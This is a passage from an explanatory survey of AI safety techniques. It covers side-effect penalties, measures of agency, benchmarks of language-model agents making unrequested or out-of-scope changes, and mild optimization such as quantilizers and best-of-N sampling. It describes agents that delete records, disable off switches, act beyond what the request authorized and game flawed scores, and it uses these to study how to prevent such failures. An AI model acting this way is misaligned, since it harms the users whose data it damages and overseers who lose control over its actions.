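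Failures can also come from mistaken beliefs. Arghal and colleagues trained a separate program to reconstruct, from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity, a map of the model's apparent beliefs about where it was in the maze. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the reconstructed map. The evidence that those beliefs caused the moves is weak, because the maps were only about 70% to 75% accurate and the model's choices didn't change when the researchers altered the activity in single layers at the points they had read it from.

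Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that heads for the cheese may want that piece, any piece, or to stop being hungry, and its path through the maze fits all three. A second mouse makes the goal harder to infer, because each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable. The accounts agent might likewise be trying to settle invoices, to settle them by Friday, or to produce a report that pleases the clerk.

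A score is relative to the goal someone has written down. MacDermott and colleagues largely accept this when they describe their measure as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. A relative score can still be useful for comparing two versions of an agent on the same goal, but it is much less useful for concluding that an agent has no hidden goals.

### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. Albantakis describes it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors later pick up, which is the most information that the agent could send to its own future observations by acting:

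empowerment = maximum over p(a) of [H(S′) − H(S′ | A)]

In this formula, S′ is what the agent later observes. The maximum runs over every possible way of choosing actions, so the agent's actual choices don't affect the value. If four tools have four distinguishable results, empowerment is 2 bits, even if the agent only uses one tool. If two of the tools have the same result, empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. To calculate empowerment, an evaluator needs to know how likely each observation is after each action, but doesn't need a record of the agent's behavior.

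Empowerment therefore measures how much an agent could affect, which is closer to access than to autonomy. It rises when the company adds a tool with a new effect, and stays the same when the company prescribes the order of work but leaves every tool callable. It also measures access incompletely, because it counts only effects that the agent can observe and weights them all equally. For example, the ability to email a customer who never replies may add nothing to empowerment, however much the email affects the customer.

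### Four programs with the same tools

Suppose overdue invoices come in four kinds, equally common and in random order. Each kind needs a different one of four tools, and each tool has a distinct, visible result. Four programs with access to all the tools would get these scores, in bits per invoice:

| Program | Conditional entropy | Bertschinger's Aₘ | Goal-directedness toward settling invoices | Empowerment |
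|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycles through the tools in a fixed order | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Picks a tool at random | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Follows a developer's rule for each kind of invoice | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Works out for itself which tool the invoice needs | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The last two programs differ most in discretion, but they get the same score on every measure. They take the same actions, and the only difference is whether the developer or the agent worked out what to do.

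An evaluator can separate them by predicting each action from the company's written procedure rather than from everything the agent sees, and guessing evenly among the tools where the procedure doesn't specify one. The developer's rule predicts every action of the third program, so that program gets 0 bits. "Settle the invoices" doesn't predict any particular tool, so the fourth program gets 2 bits. The random program also gets 2, but its goal-directedness of 0 distinguishes it from the fourth. This method requires only the logs and an honest account of the procedure, including any rules in the code.

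She could also introduce a fifth kind of invoice that the rule doesn't cover. The third program would stop or handle the invoice wrongly, while the fourth might find a way to settle it. MacDermott and colleagues similarly suggest that changing the circumstances may distinguish an agent's true goals from ones that merely happened to fit its behavior.

### Removing agency at its source

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) favors building AI that has no goals and therefore no means to choose. It defines agency as the ability to change the world to achieve goals. According to the paper, developers can weaken a dangerous agent by narrowing its knowledge, restricting its actions or shortening its planning horizon. An agent limited in any of these ways still pursues goals.

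Their alternative, "Scientist AI", explains and predicts. Its world model generates theories that could account for the data, and its inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If a clerk asked whether a customer would pay within a week of a reminder, the system would only return a probability and an explanation. Training has a single best solution, the correct probability given the data, so a perfectly trained system would have no discretion over its answer. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring the system closer to that solution.

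The design also includes precautions against agency emerging by accident. The training objective doesn't depend on interactions with the real world, so the system can't earn a better score by changing events. Users can also ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the AI doesn't exist or has no influence. Otherwise, an election forecast could sway voters and cause the result it predicts.

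But a good predictor is most of what an agent needs. Someone could supply the rest with a short program:

1. List some possible actions.
2. Ask the predictor how likely each one is to get the invoice paid.
3. Carry out the action with the highest probability.
4. Record the result and start again.

If the predictor gives a polite reminder a 60% chance of success, a phone call 70% and a threat of legal action 85%, the program threatens the customer. The combined system has a goal even though the predictor has none, and it is an agent by Bengio and colleagues' definition. Their plans already go partly in this direction, since they want to turn predictions into designs for experiments and to use the system as a guardrail that estimates the harm from another agent's proposed action and decides whether to allow it.

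Asking about an imagined world keeps the predictor from steering events through its answers, but it doesn't prevent anyone from building an agent by putting those answers in a loop. Such an agent's goal would still be easier to check than a trained agent's, because it would be written in a few lines that a person can read and correct. An evaluator has to infer a trained agent's goal from its behavior, with all the difficulties that Rajcic and Søgaard describe. The company would also have to control who can connect the predictor to its mail server, which is a limit on access.

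## Penalties for side effects

A company can also leave an agent free to choose its tools and plans, but lower its reward for every change the task doesn't need. The agent keeps the same goal, access and review points. Researchers call this approach "low impact" or "impact regularization".

The usual example is a robot that has to carry a box across a room with a vase in its way. If the designer rewards only speed, the robot breaks the vase. She could add a penalty for broken vases, but she can't list everything else the robot might damage. A general penalty on change would cover the things she forgot, but it would still have to let the robot move the box.

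### Defining "impact"

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed giving an AI the goal

U = u − μR

Here u scores the task, R measures the AI's impact, and μ sets how heavily impact counts. u has an upper bound but R does not, so no amount of success can outweigh an enormous impact. R measures impact relative to a world in which nobody managed to turn the AI on.

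Defining R is the hard part, because everything an AI does changes something. In one of Armstrong and Levinstein's examples, an AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter, who eats apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and decides a close election. They don't want to count this as high impact, since many trivial events could have swung the result. They therefore consider only what someone could predict in advance.

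One of their definitions describes the world by millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is one complete set of values,

R = maximum over V of |P(V | AI on) − P(V | AI off)|

An AI that seized control of the world would probably disturb many of these variables in the process, but one that filtered spam would not. Another definition uses detectability, meaning how much evidence an observer would need, perhaps 50 years later, to tell whether the AI had ever run.

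Setting μ is also difficult. A designer could start with a value so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI becomes useful. But she doesn't know how wide the useful range is, so after a million reductions that leave the AI doing nothing, the next might take it straight to dangerous behavior. Some useful work may also be impossible at any setting, because people would notice that the AI had done something and react to it.

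Armstrong and Levinstein suggest exempting the intended effect from the penalty, for example the content of one message, though that message could then be dangerous. They also imagine two AIs that help aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. Each supplies one coordinate and assumes that the other AI is off, so its own coordinate would achieve nothing and counts as low impact. Together they deflect the asteroid. In the same way, many low-impact AIs could together have a large impact that the designer doesn't want and that none of them is penalized for.

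The paper has no experiments, and nobody could compute these definitions for the real world. Later researchers used tiny simulated worlds, where a program can list every possible state.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split the penalty into two choices: a baseline state to compare with, and a measure of how far the current state deviates from it. At each step the agent receives

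task reward − β × deviation

where β is the weight of the penalty. The obvious measure of deviation is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. But once an agent has done anything irreversible, it can't get back at all, and the penalty is already at its maximum. Breaking a hundred vases then costs no more than breaking one.

Relative reachability instead counts how many possible states the agent has made harder to reach. The calculation has three steps:

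1. For any two states x and y, define R(x; y) as the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps from x to y by the best route and γ is a discount factor. R is 1 if the agent is already in y, and 0 if it can never get there.
2. For every state s, subtract its reachability from the current state from its reachability from the baseline. Count any gain as zero.
3. Average the losses over all states:

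deviation = (1 ÷ number of states) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

Suppose the accounts agent's world consists of one invoice, which is open or closed, and one archive of old records, which exists or doesn't. The agent can close the invoice, reopen it or delete the archive, each in one step, but nobody can restore the archive. With γ = 0.9, the reachabilities are:

| State to reach | If the agent does nothing | After closing the invoice | After deleting the archive |
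|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice open, archive kept | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Invoice closed, archive kept | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Invoice open, archive deleted | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Invoice closed, archive deleted | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Average loss** | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.475 |

The penalty for deleting the archive is ten times the penalty for closing the invoice, although nobody told the agent that archives matter. With γ = 1, only irreversible changes count, so the penalty is 0 for closing the invoice and 0.5 for deleting the archive. If there were two archives, the penalty would still be 0.5 for deleting the first, and it would be 0.75 for deleting both. Each further deletion increases the penalty by a smaller amount.

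The calculation treats all states as equally important. People care much more about some states than others, so Krakovna and colleagues suggest that people could supply weights for them.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaced reachable states with achievable goals. The designer picks some auxiliary goals, which the agent isn't supposed to pursue but should neither lose nor gain much ability to achieve. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect for that goal if it took action a in state s and then pursued the goal as well as possible. The penalty compares each action with doing nothing:

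penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

reward = task reward − λ × penalty

Suppose the auxiliary goals are answering an auditor's questions and writing a sales report. Deleting the archive would lower the value for the auditor's questions from 5 to 0 and for the sales report from 4 to 3. The changes add up to 5 + 1 = 6, so a weight of λ = 0.5 gives a penalty of 3. If deleting the archive earned 2 points for freeing storage space, the agent's total would be 2 − 3 = −1, so it would leave the archive alone.

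The result depends on how the designer scales the penalty. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli divide it by the total value available after doing nothing, here 5 + 4 = 9, so that the units of the auxiliary goals don't matter. A later version divides by the number of goals:

| Version | Penalty at λ = 0.5 | Net reward for deleting | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.5 × 6 = 3 | −1 | Keep the archive |
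| Divided by the number of goals | 0.5 × 6 ÷ 2 = 1.5 | 0.5 | Delete it |
| Divided by the value of doing nothing | 0.5 × 6 ÷ 9 ≈ 0.33 | 1.67 | Delete it |

A weight of 0.5 therefore tells an operator nothing about how cautious an agent is unless she also knows the scaling.

Relative reachability penalizes only losses, while attainable utility preservation also penalizes gains. If the agent gave itself administrator rights and the value of the first goal rose from 5 to 9, the penalty would include those 4 points. Turner and colleagues penalize gains because an agent that disables its off switch keeps its ability to achieve almost every goal, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage it from disabling the switch. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing gains can also discourage desirable changes.

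The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what the designer cares about. In one of the gridworlds, five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent the side effect. Turner and colleagues think this works because most goals depend on the same things, so breaking a machine, for example, interferes with every goal that requires it.

### Choosing a baseline

Both penalties need a baseline, and each of the usual choices can encourage the agent to do something its designer doesn't want:

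| Baseline | What the agent's effects are compared with | Failure it invites | In the accounts office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | Blocking other people's changes | The agent deletes payments that the clerk records during the day |
| Inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had never acted | Undoing the task's own benefits | The agent collects a debt, takes its reward and refunds the customer |
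| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Neglecting delayed effects | The agent schedules a script that deletes the archive tonight, and by then the deletion is part of the baseline |

Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated the first two failures in gridworlds, simulated rooms made of a few squares. In one, a conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi toward a hungry customer. With a starting-state baseline, agents under both penalties took the sushi off the belt to stop the customer from eating it, which would be irreversible. In another, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt. With an inaction baseline, most versions of the penalties led the agent to rescue the vase, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break, since it would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

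Stepwise inaction avoids both failures because it penalizes each action once, when the agent takes it. To catch delayed effects, the method also simulates what would happen if the agent then did nothing for a while. The simulation shows that the scheduled script will delete the archive, so the agent is penalized when it schedules the script.

This fix is incomplete. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens a door to go to the store. If the door stays open, the wind will come in and knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door. One step later, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door.

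Doing nothing can also be a dangerous default. If an agent driving along a winding road did nothing, it would crash at almost any moment. The 2018 paper notes that such an agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it too. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, add that the agent might decide that the least disruptive action is to take its hands off the wheel.

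### Preserving future tasks

The 2020 paper derives a penalty from the idea that side effects matter because someone may later want to use the same environment for something else. The agent gets a bonus for remaining able to do a range of possible future tasks, each of which consists of reaching some state. A task that would take n steps from the current state contributes γⁿ, and the bonus is the average of these contributions. Breaking the vase reduces the bonus because it rules out every later task that needs the vase.

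By itself, the bonus would also give the agent a reason to take food away from a person who is about to eat it. The bonus is therefore measured against a baseline in which the agent has done nothing since the start. If the task would take n′ steps from the baseline, it contributes γ to the power of n or n′, whichever is larger. Once the customer would have eaten the sushi in the baseline, n′ is infinite and the task contributes nothing, so the agent can't gain by taking the sushi away. In worlds without chance events, this gives the same incentives as relative reachability.

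They tested the method on the sushi belt, a vase in the agent's path, and puzzles in which the agent has to push boxes out of its way. One puzzle comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments. The agent can take a short route that pushes a box into a corner for good, or a longer one that leaves the box movable. The table lists the average number of unwanted acts per attempt:

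| Extra reward | Sushi taken | Vase broken | Box stuck | Two-box puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with a neural network's estimates | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

The exact method ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. On the same puzzle, the neural network version averaged about one side effect instead of three.

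Comparing with inaction since the start gives the agent a reason to close the door, which stepwise inaction doesn't. But the same baseline led agents in 2018 to put the rescued vase back on the belt, and the 2020 experiments did not test for this behavior. The two cases are hard to tell apart mathematically because closing the door and returning the vase both bring the world closer to what would have happened without the agent. Only the purpose of the task makes closing the door helpful and returning the vase absurd.

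*Be Considerate* (2021) points out that the bonus also depends on what the agent itself can still do. An accounts agent that locked the clerk out of the archive but kept its own access would lose none of its bonus, because it could still complete every future task.

### From gridworlds to SafeLife

Turner and colleagues tried several penalties in five gridworlds that tested for irreversible damage, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, undoing a rescue, and interfering with a delivery. Attainable utility preservation with a stepwise baseline and simulated delays got the best outcome in all five. Relative reachability, which used an inaction baseline and penalized only losses, failed the off-switch and rescue tests. Turner and colleagues expect it would pass if it used their baseline and penalized gains too, so the results are stronger evidence for those design choices than for measuring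 goals instead of states.

Wainwright and Eckersley built a much harder test, SafeLife, on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbors they have. The agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns. Fragile green patterns nearby have no effect on its reward, but the side-effect score measures how much the agent disturbs them compared with what would have happened without it. Some levels also contain "spawners", which create new cells at random. Simply penalizing differences from the starting state worked badly there because it encouraged agents to destroy the new patterns.

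Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, brought attainable utility preservation to SafeLife, whose levels have billions of states where the gridworlds had dozens. They used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration, and compared the results with ordinary training by the same algorithm:

| Task | Side effects, relative to ordinary training | Reward |
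|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns near spawners | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |

These are good results for a goal that nobody chose by hand, but the researchers tested the agents on the same levels used in training. In the easiest building task, raising the weight λ from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

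*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) concluded that impact penalties were promising for some side effects but left important problems unsolved.

### Side effects in language-model agents

The older penalties are difficult to apply to an agent that handles email and bookkeeping. They require a way to recognize states, a simulation of what would happen if the agent did nothing, and estimates of how well the agent could pursue other goals. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that these penalties work only in fairly simple environments, whereas advanced agents act in open-ended ones that nobody can observe completely.

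Most tests from 2026 therefore check instead whether the user's request authorized the change. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABENCH, a set of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers list the changes the request authorizes. A program then extracts every change the agent made, removes the authorized ones and some minor bookkeeping, and counts the rest as "collateral damage". If a user asks to cancel one meeting and the agent cancels the whole series, the task succeeds but the agent has caused damage.

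Eleven language models completed 89.2% of the tasks and caused collateral damage in 15.2% of runs, including 12.8% of the successful ones. Much of this damage came from ambiguous requests, such as one to forward "the Q3 Plan email" when there are two. In these tasks, any change a model makes before asking for clarification counts as damage, and the models made such a change 38.8% of the time. In the unambiguous tasks, only 4.1% of successful runs caused damage.

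Success rates are a poor guide to side effects. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 each completed about 88% of the tasks, but DeepSeek caused damage in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. Newer models have since appeared, so the method will probably stay useful longer than the rankings. The method doesn't measure severity, so an unnecessary comment on an internal ticket counts as much as a confidential email to the wrong person, although the benchmark separately reports which changes reach outsiders.

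Coding agents have similar problems. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu (2026) ran four coding products about 7,500 times on harmless tasks and looked for actions outside the task's scope. On matched tasks, Claude Code went out of scope in 0% of runs when the prompt stated what it was authorized to do, and in 17.1% without that statement. An agent can therefore appear careful in a test because the prompt states limits that a real user would leave unsaid. *SNARE* (2026) reports a rate of 19.5% over 10,000 runs, but its scenarios were designed to provoke this behavior, so the figure doesn't estimate how often it occurs in ordinary use.

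Writing lists of authorized changes is laborious, so some evaluators use language models as judges. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) uses a rubric that covers how vague the request was, how reversible the actions were, and whether many small unrequested changes piled up. But judges may not recognize side effects reliably. In *AgentHorizon* (2026), the best of ten judges correctly labeled 24.1% of bad side effects, compared with 72.9% of misunderstandings. The 24.1% figure counts only exact matches, so the judge may have caught some of the other side effects under a different label.

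### How much of the older work carried over

The closest descendant of attainable utility preservation comes from Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They keep its formula but replace the auxiliary goals with scores from a panel of "overseers", which can be weaker language models:

score of an action = its usefulness − λ × Σ |overseer's score for it − overseer's score for the cautious option|

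Overman and Bayati also adjust λ automatically. After each action, λ changes by η × (loss − target), where the loss measures any violation and η sets the size of the adjustment. With η = 0.1 and a target of 10%, a violation with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09 and a clean action lowers it by 0.01, so it takes nine clean actions to offset one violation. This partly solves Armstrong and Levinstein's problem of how to set μ. But λ rises only after a violation, so the method is unsuitable where the first violation could be a catastrophe. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it controls a long-run rate and is less suited to very rare disasters.

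One test of the penalty used a text adventure game from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark in which people have marked unethical choices. Without the penalty, the agent had a violation rate of 21.5% and an average reward of 54. With a target violation rate of 15%, the agent's rate was 12.7% and its reward was 55.5. With a target of 5%, its rate was 6.2% and its reward was 39.5. In a separate coding test, the method also kept a deliberately misaligned agent close to the target rate, though that agent solved fewer problems than an unrestricted one.

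The new penalty has a similar formula to the original but measures something different. The original measures how much an action changes what the agent can achieve, while the new one measures how differently the overseers judge the action and the cautious option. As a result, an action that changes a great deal incurs no penalty if the overseers fail to notice, and an action they consider safer than the cautious option is still penalized.

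Other researchers have kept reversibility but dropped the calculation over all states. *POLAR* (2026) scores tool calls from 0 to 1. A call gets the most credit if another call reverses it, less if another call compensates for it at some loss, and none if it uses something up or has an external side effect. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates what an agent knows, which a developer can always roll back, from what it has changed in the world. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) also sorts agents' actions by reversibility and cites relative reachability. Reversibility classes like these could replace the hand-picked weights in a count of changes between reviews.

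*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reuses an old test environment, the box puzzle, with language-model agents and doesn't mention safety to them. Pushing the box into the corner earns 45 visible points, but a hidden penalty reduces its value to 35. The detour earns 43 points and has no penalty. The agents have to learn from experience that the short route is worse.

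### Minimizing impact or minimizing autonomy

An agent can have a great deal of autonomy and little impact, or the reverse. Suppose the accounts agent works through the night, reads the whole ledger and saves one report on which customers are likely to pay. It takes 200 steps without review, which puts it at the top of Feng and colleagues' scale, but it has changed only one file. The next morning, the clerk approves each step, so the longest unreviewed run is a single step. But one of the approved steps, labeled "clean up old files", deletes the archive, including the auditor's records.

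The case for minimizing impact is that the company's goal is to avoid damage. Reviewing the overnight agent more often would take up the clerk's time and prevent almost no damage. But the company should minimize only the changes that the task doesn't need, because an agent that minimized all impact would do nothing. Someone has to decide which changes those are. Even then, the penalty may miss harm that hardly affects which other goals the agent could achieve, such as a threatening email to a customer.

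Autonomy is easier to measure than side effects, because a company can count unreviewed steps without a model of the world. That is a good reason to regulate autonomous operation, as the 2025 paper on regulation recommends. Limiting autonomy also seems to reduce side effects. On a subset of the SABENCH tasks, instructing three models to confirm their actions cut collateral damage by 52% to 71%, but lowered their task completion rates by 13 to 17 percentage points. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that in Qu's tests the more permissive products took unrequested actions much more often than OpenHands, which asks before continuing. That comparison is weaker evidence, because the products differ in other ways.

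Where the company can identify unneeded, hard-to-reverse changes, it is better to minimize those than the length of unreviewed runs. The accounts company can identify them among deletions, credit notes and emails, so it could let the agent read and draft for hours and have the clerk review only those three kinds of action. For tools whose effects nobody can list in advance, such as one that runs arbitrary scripts, it is safer to keep unreviewed runs short, though this protects the archive only if the clerk reads the script before she approves it.

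## Limits on how hard an agent optimizes

A side-effect penalty changes the agent's score, but the agent still searches for the plan that scores highest. Mild optimization limits how hard the agent searches and leaves the score unchanged, even if it is a flawed one such as the number of invoices closed.

### Why hard search finds unintended solutions

A score can be accurate for nearly everything people do and badly wrong about something rare. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyze a simple case. A language model usually gives a good output, but gives a bad one with a small probability ε. An automated judge, which stands in for a human expert, mistakenly scores the bad outputs higher than the good ones by a margin γ. Training the model against this judge multiplies the odds of a bad output by e^(βγ), where β is the strength of the optimization.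 If 1% of outputs are bad at first and the margin is 1, the bad outputs soon take over:

| Optimization strength β | Share of bad outputs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 2 | 7% |
| 5 | 60% |
| 10 | 99.6% |

The judge is equally wrong in every row. It misjudges only 1% of the original outputs, so an expert who checked 50 of them would probably find no mistakes. A small worked example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows that even a score that rises with real quality on ordinary outputs can fail this way.

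Researchers call this over-optimization, or Goodhart's law, after the economist who observed that a measure can stop working once people make it a target. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which optimizing against an imperfect score eventually lowered performance on a better one.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes four forms of Goodhart's law, which tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimization. In the regressional form, the top-scoring option owes its score partly to luck. In the causal form, the agent raises the score without affecting what the score used to indicate. In the extremal form, the agent reaches unusual situations where the score no longer tracks quality. In the adversarial form, somebody manipulates the score. A test with weak optimization may therefore reveal only the milder problems.

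### Satisficing

The oldest way to optimize less is to settle for a good enough result, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) describes it as aiming for an aspiration level instead of an optimum, so a range of outcomes counts as success. For example, the accounts agent could consider plans one at a time and adopt the first that it expects to close at least 30 of the 40 invoices.

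The level has to be realistic, because in that paper's model an agent whose level is too high never settles on an option. The order in which the agent considers options also matters. A satisficer doesn't need to look for extreme plans, but it has no reason to reject one that meets its level. The credit-note plan closes all 40 invoices, so an agent that considers it first will adopt it.

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong (2011) objects that a satisficer that can rewrite itself may find that becoming a maximizer is the easiest way to reach its target, because an agent that maximizes a score will, on average, do at least as well by that score as one that satisfices.

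One commenter on the post describes a satisficer on a game show whose target is an expected value of at least 9 paperclips. If it loses a coin toss, it gets 8. If it wins, the host offers it 9, which it can refuse to get 10. A satisficer would accept the 9, so before the toss it expects (8 + 9) ÷ 2 = 8.5 and misses its target. A maximizer would refuse the 9 and therefore expects (8 + 10) ÷ 2 = 9, so the satisficer can meet its target only by becoming a maximizer before the toss.

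Other commenters reply that the designer should put the limit into the goal by giving no credit beyond 9 paperclips. Both agents then expect credit for 8.5 paperclips, so changing gains nothing. But an agent with a capped goal still maximizes its chance of reaching the cap. Armstrong's example is an agent that obsessively counts the paperclips it already has. A satisficer could also build a helper that maximizes, and leave it running after reaching the target.

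### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits its search to actions from a source that people already trust. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a paper for a 2016 workshop, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that studies risks from AI.) A quantilizer works in four steps:

1. Take a trusted distribution D, such as the messages that clerks send in a given situation, with their frequencies.
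2. Rank the messages by the agent's score.
3. Keep the best fraction q, measured by frequency.
4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its frequency.

With q = 1 the agent imitates the clerks, and as q approaches 0 it picks the highest-scoring message that a clerk might send.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a short proof of the main guarantee. Keeping a fraction q and scaling the probabilities back up to 1 multiplies each remaining one by 1/q. If Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer picks action a,

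Q(a) ≤ D(a) ÷ q

(At the cutoff, the agent may keep only part of an action's probability.) Let c(a) be the hidden cost of an action, which the score leaves out and which is never negative. Then

expected cost = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ D(a) c(a) ÷ q = (expected cost under D) ÷ q

Suppose the clerks' messages cause a $1 million loss once in 10,000, perhaps by revealing a customer's confidential terms, and otherwise cost nothing. The expected cost is $100 per message. In the worst case, the faulty score ranks all the disastrous messages among the best:

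| Fraction kept (q) | Highest possible chance of the loss | Highest possible expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | $100 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 100 | $10,000 |
| 0.0001 | Certain | $1 million |

The company only needs to know that dangerous messages are rare among those its clerks write, not which ones are dangerous. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap in which one is rotten. Taylor also proved that quantilizing is optimal among strategies with the same limit on harm.

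The same calculation applies to credit notes. Suppose clerks cancel 2% of overdue invoices in full, and the agent's score ranks cancellation first because it closes an invoice at once. A maximizer cancels all 40 invoices. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 cancels 20%, or about 8, which is much better but still ten times the clerks' average of 0.8. At q = 0.02, the quantilizer also cancels all 40.

Quantilizers partly avoid the problem Armstrong raised. If clerks hardly ever build maximizers, the quantilizer will hardly ever build one either, no matter how well that would score. This protection is weaker if clerks routinely pass their reminders to marketing software that maximizes the response rate.

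The guarantee also fails if the score can leave out benefits as well as costs. Suppose half the clerks' messages have a hidden cost of $1,000 and the other half a hidden benefit of $1,000. The average hidden cost is zero, so the guaranteed limit, 1/q times that average, is also zero. But if the score ranks the costly half higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 sends only those messages and loses $1,000 on each. Carey proves that if hidden costs and benefits are both unlimited, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

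Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the proxy score differed from true performance. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to travel forward but earned its proxy reward for leaning forward, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent learned to lean and fall over. Quantilizers had better true performance than the optimizing agents on all three tasks. They clearly outperformed plain imitation only on the robot task, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than it on the other two. The theory's guarantee applied to only one of those two, a pinball game, so the experiments give the theory limited support.

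In the post *When to use quantilization*, Carey explains that quantilizing works better than imitation when some actions are both fairly common among people and substantially better than average. If the best clerks' messages are hardly better than the rest, a smaller q adds risk for little gain.

### Choosing more than once

The factor of 1/q applies to a single choice. If the agent chooses separately at each of five steps with q = 0.1, each choice can make a particular action 10 times as likely, so a particular sequence of five can become 10⁵ = 100,000 times as likely. Suppose the $1 million loss comes from a five-step sequence that clerks carry out once in 10,000 attempts, for an expected cost of $100 per attempt. The bound on the agent's expected cost is then 100,000 × $100 = $10 million, which provides no guarantee because the loss itself is only $1 million.

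To hold the overall factor at 10 over five steps, the agent would have to keep the best 63% of actions at each step (0.63⁵ ≈ 0.1). Over the 200 steps of the whole job, it would have to keep almost 99% at each step, so it would do little more than imitate the clerks.

The agent could instead rank complete five-step plans and choose once, which brings the factor back to 10. But the company has far fewer examples of complete plans than of single messages, so it knows less about how often they go wrong. The factor also stays at 10 if the losses add up. On average, forty messages to unrelated customers would cost $4,000 if clerks sent them and at most $40,000 if a quantilizer did. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizing to repeated decisions, assuming that losses are independent, and gives an algorithm that is not fundamentally slower than ordinary optimization.

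An agent can defeat a count of unreviewed steps by bundling many steps into one script. This is less of a problem with a quantilizer, which chooses only from a trusted distribution of actions. If that distribution is drawn from the work of clerks who don't write scripts, it contains no scripts for the quantilizer to choose.

### Best-of-N sampling and reference models

Developers of language models already use a method similar to quantilizing, called best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. One comment in *Explained simply: Quantilizers* describes it as simpler than quantilizing and almost as good. Because the chosen answer is one of N draws from the model, no answer can be more than N times as likely as it would be in a single draw, so the expected hidden harm rises by at most a factor of N. Best-of-10 thus has the same bound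 as a quantilizer with q = 0.1.

In best-of-N sampling, a larger N means harder optimization. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which optimizing an imperfect score too hard inevitably makes results worse. Its method, HedgeTune, looks for the setting at which to stop optimizing. In the paper's experiments, this kind of hedging significantly outperformed ordinary best-of-N sampling with little extra computation.

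The other common limit applies during training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on a learned score of what people prefer. Developers often subtract a penalty for departing from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this training:

maximize: average score − (1/β) × KL divergence from the reference model

If P is an output's probability in the trained model and R its probability in the reference model, the KL divergence is the average of log(P/R) over the trained model's outputs. The best solution multiplies each reference probability by e^(β × score), then rescales the results to sum to 1. The table of bad outputs above is based on this model of training, so bad outputs dominate when the penalty is too weak (β is too high).

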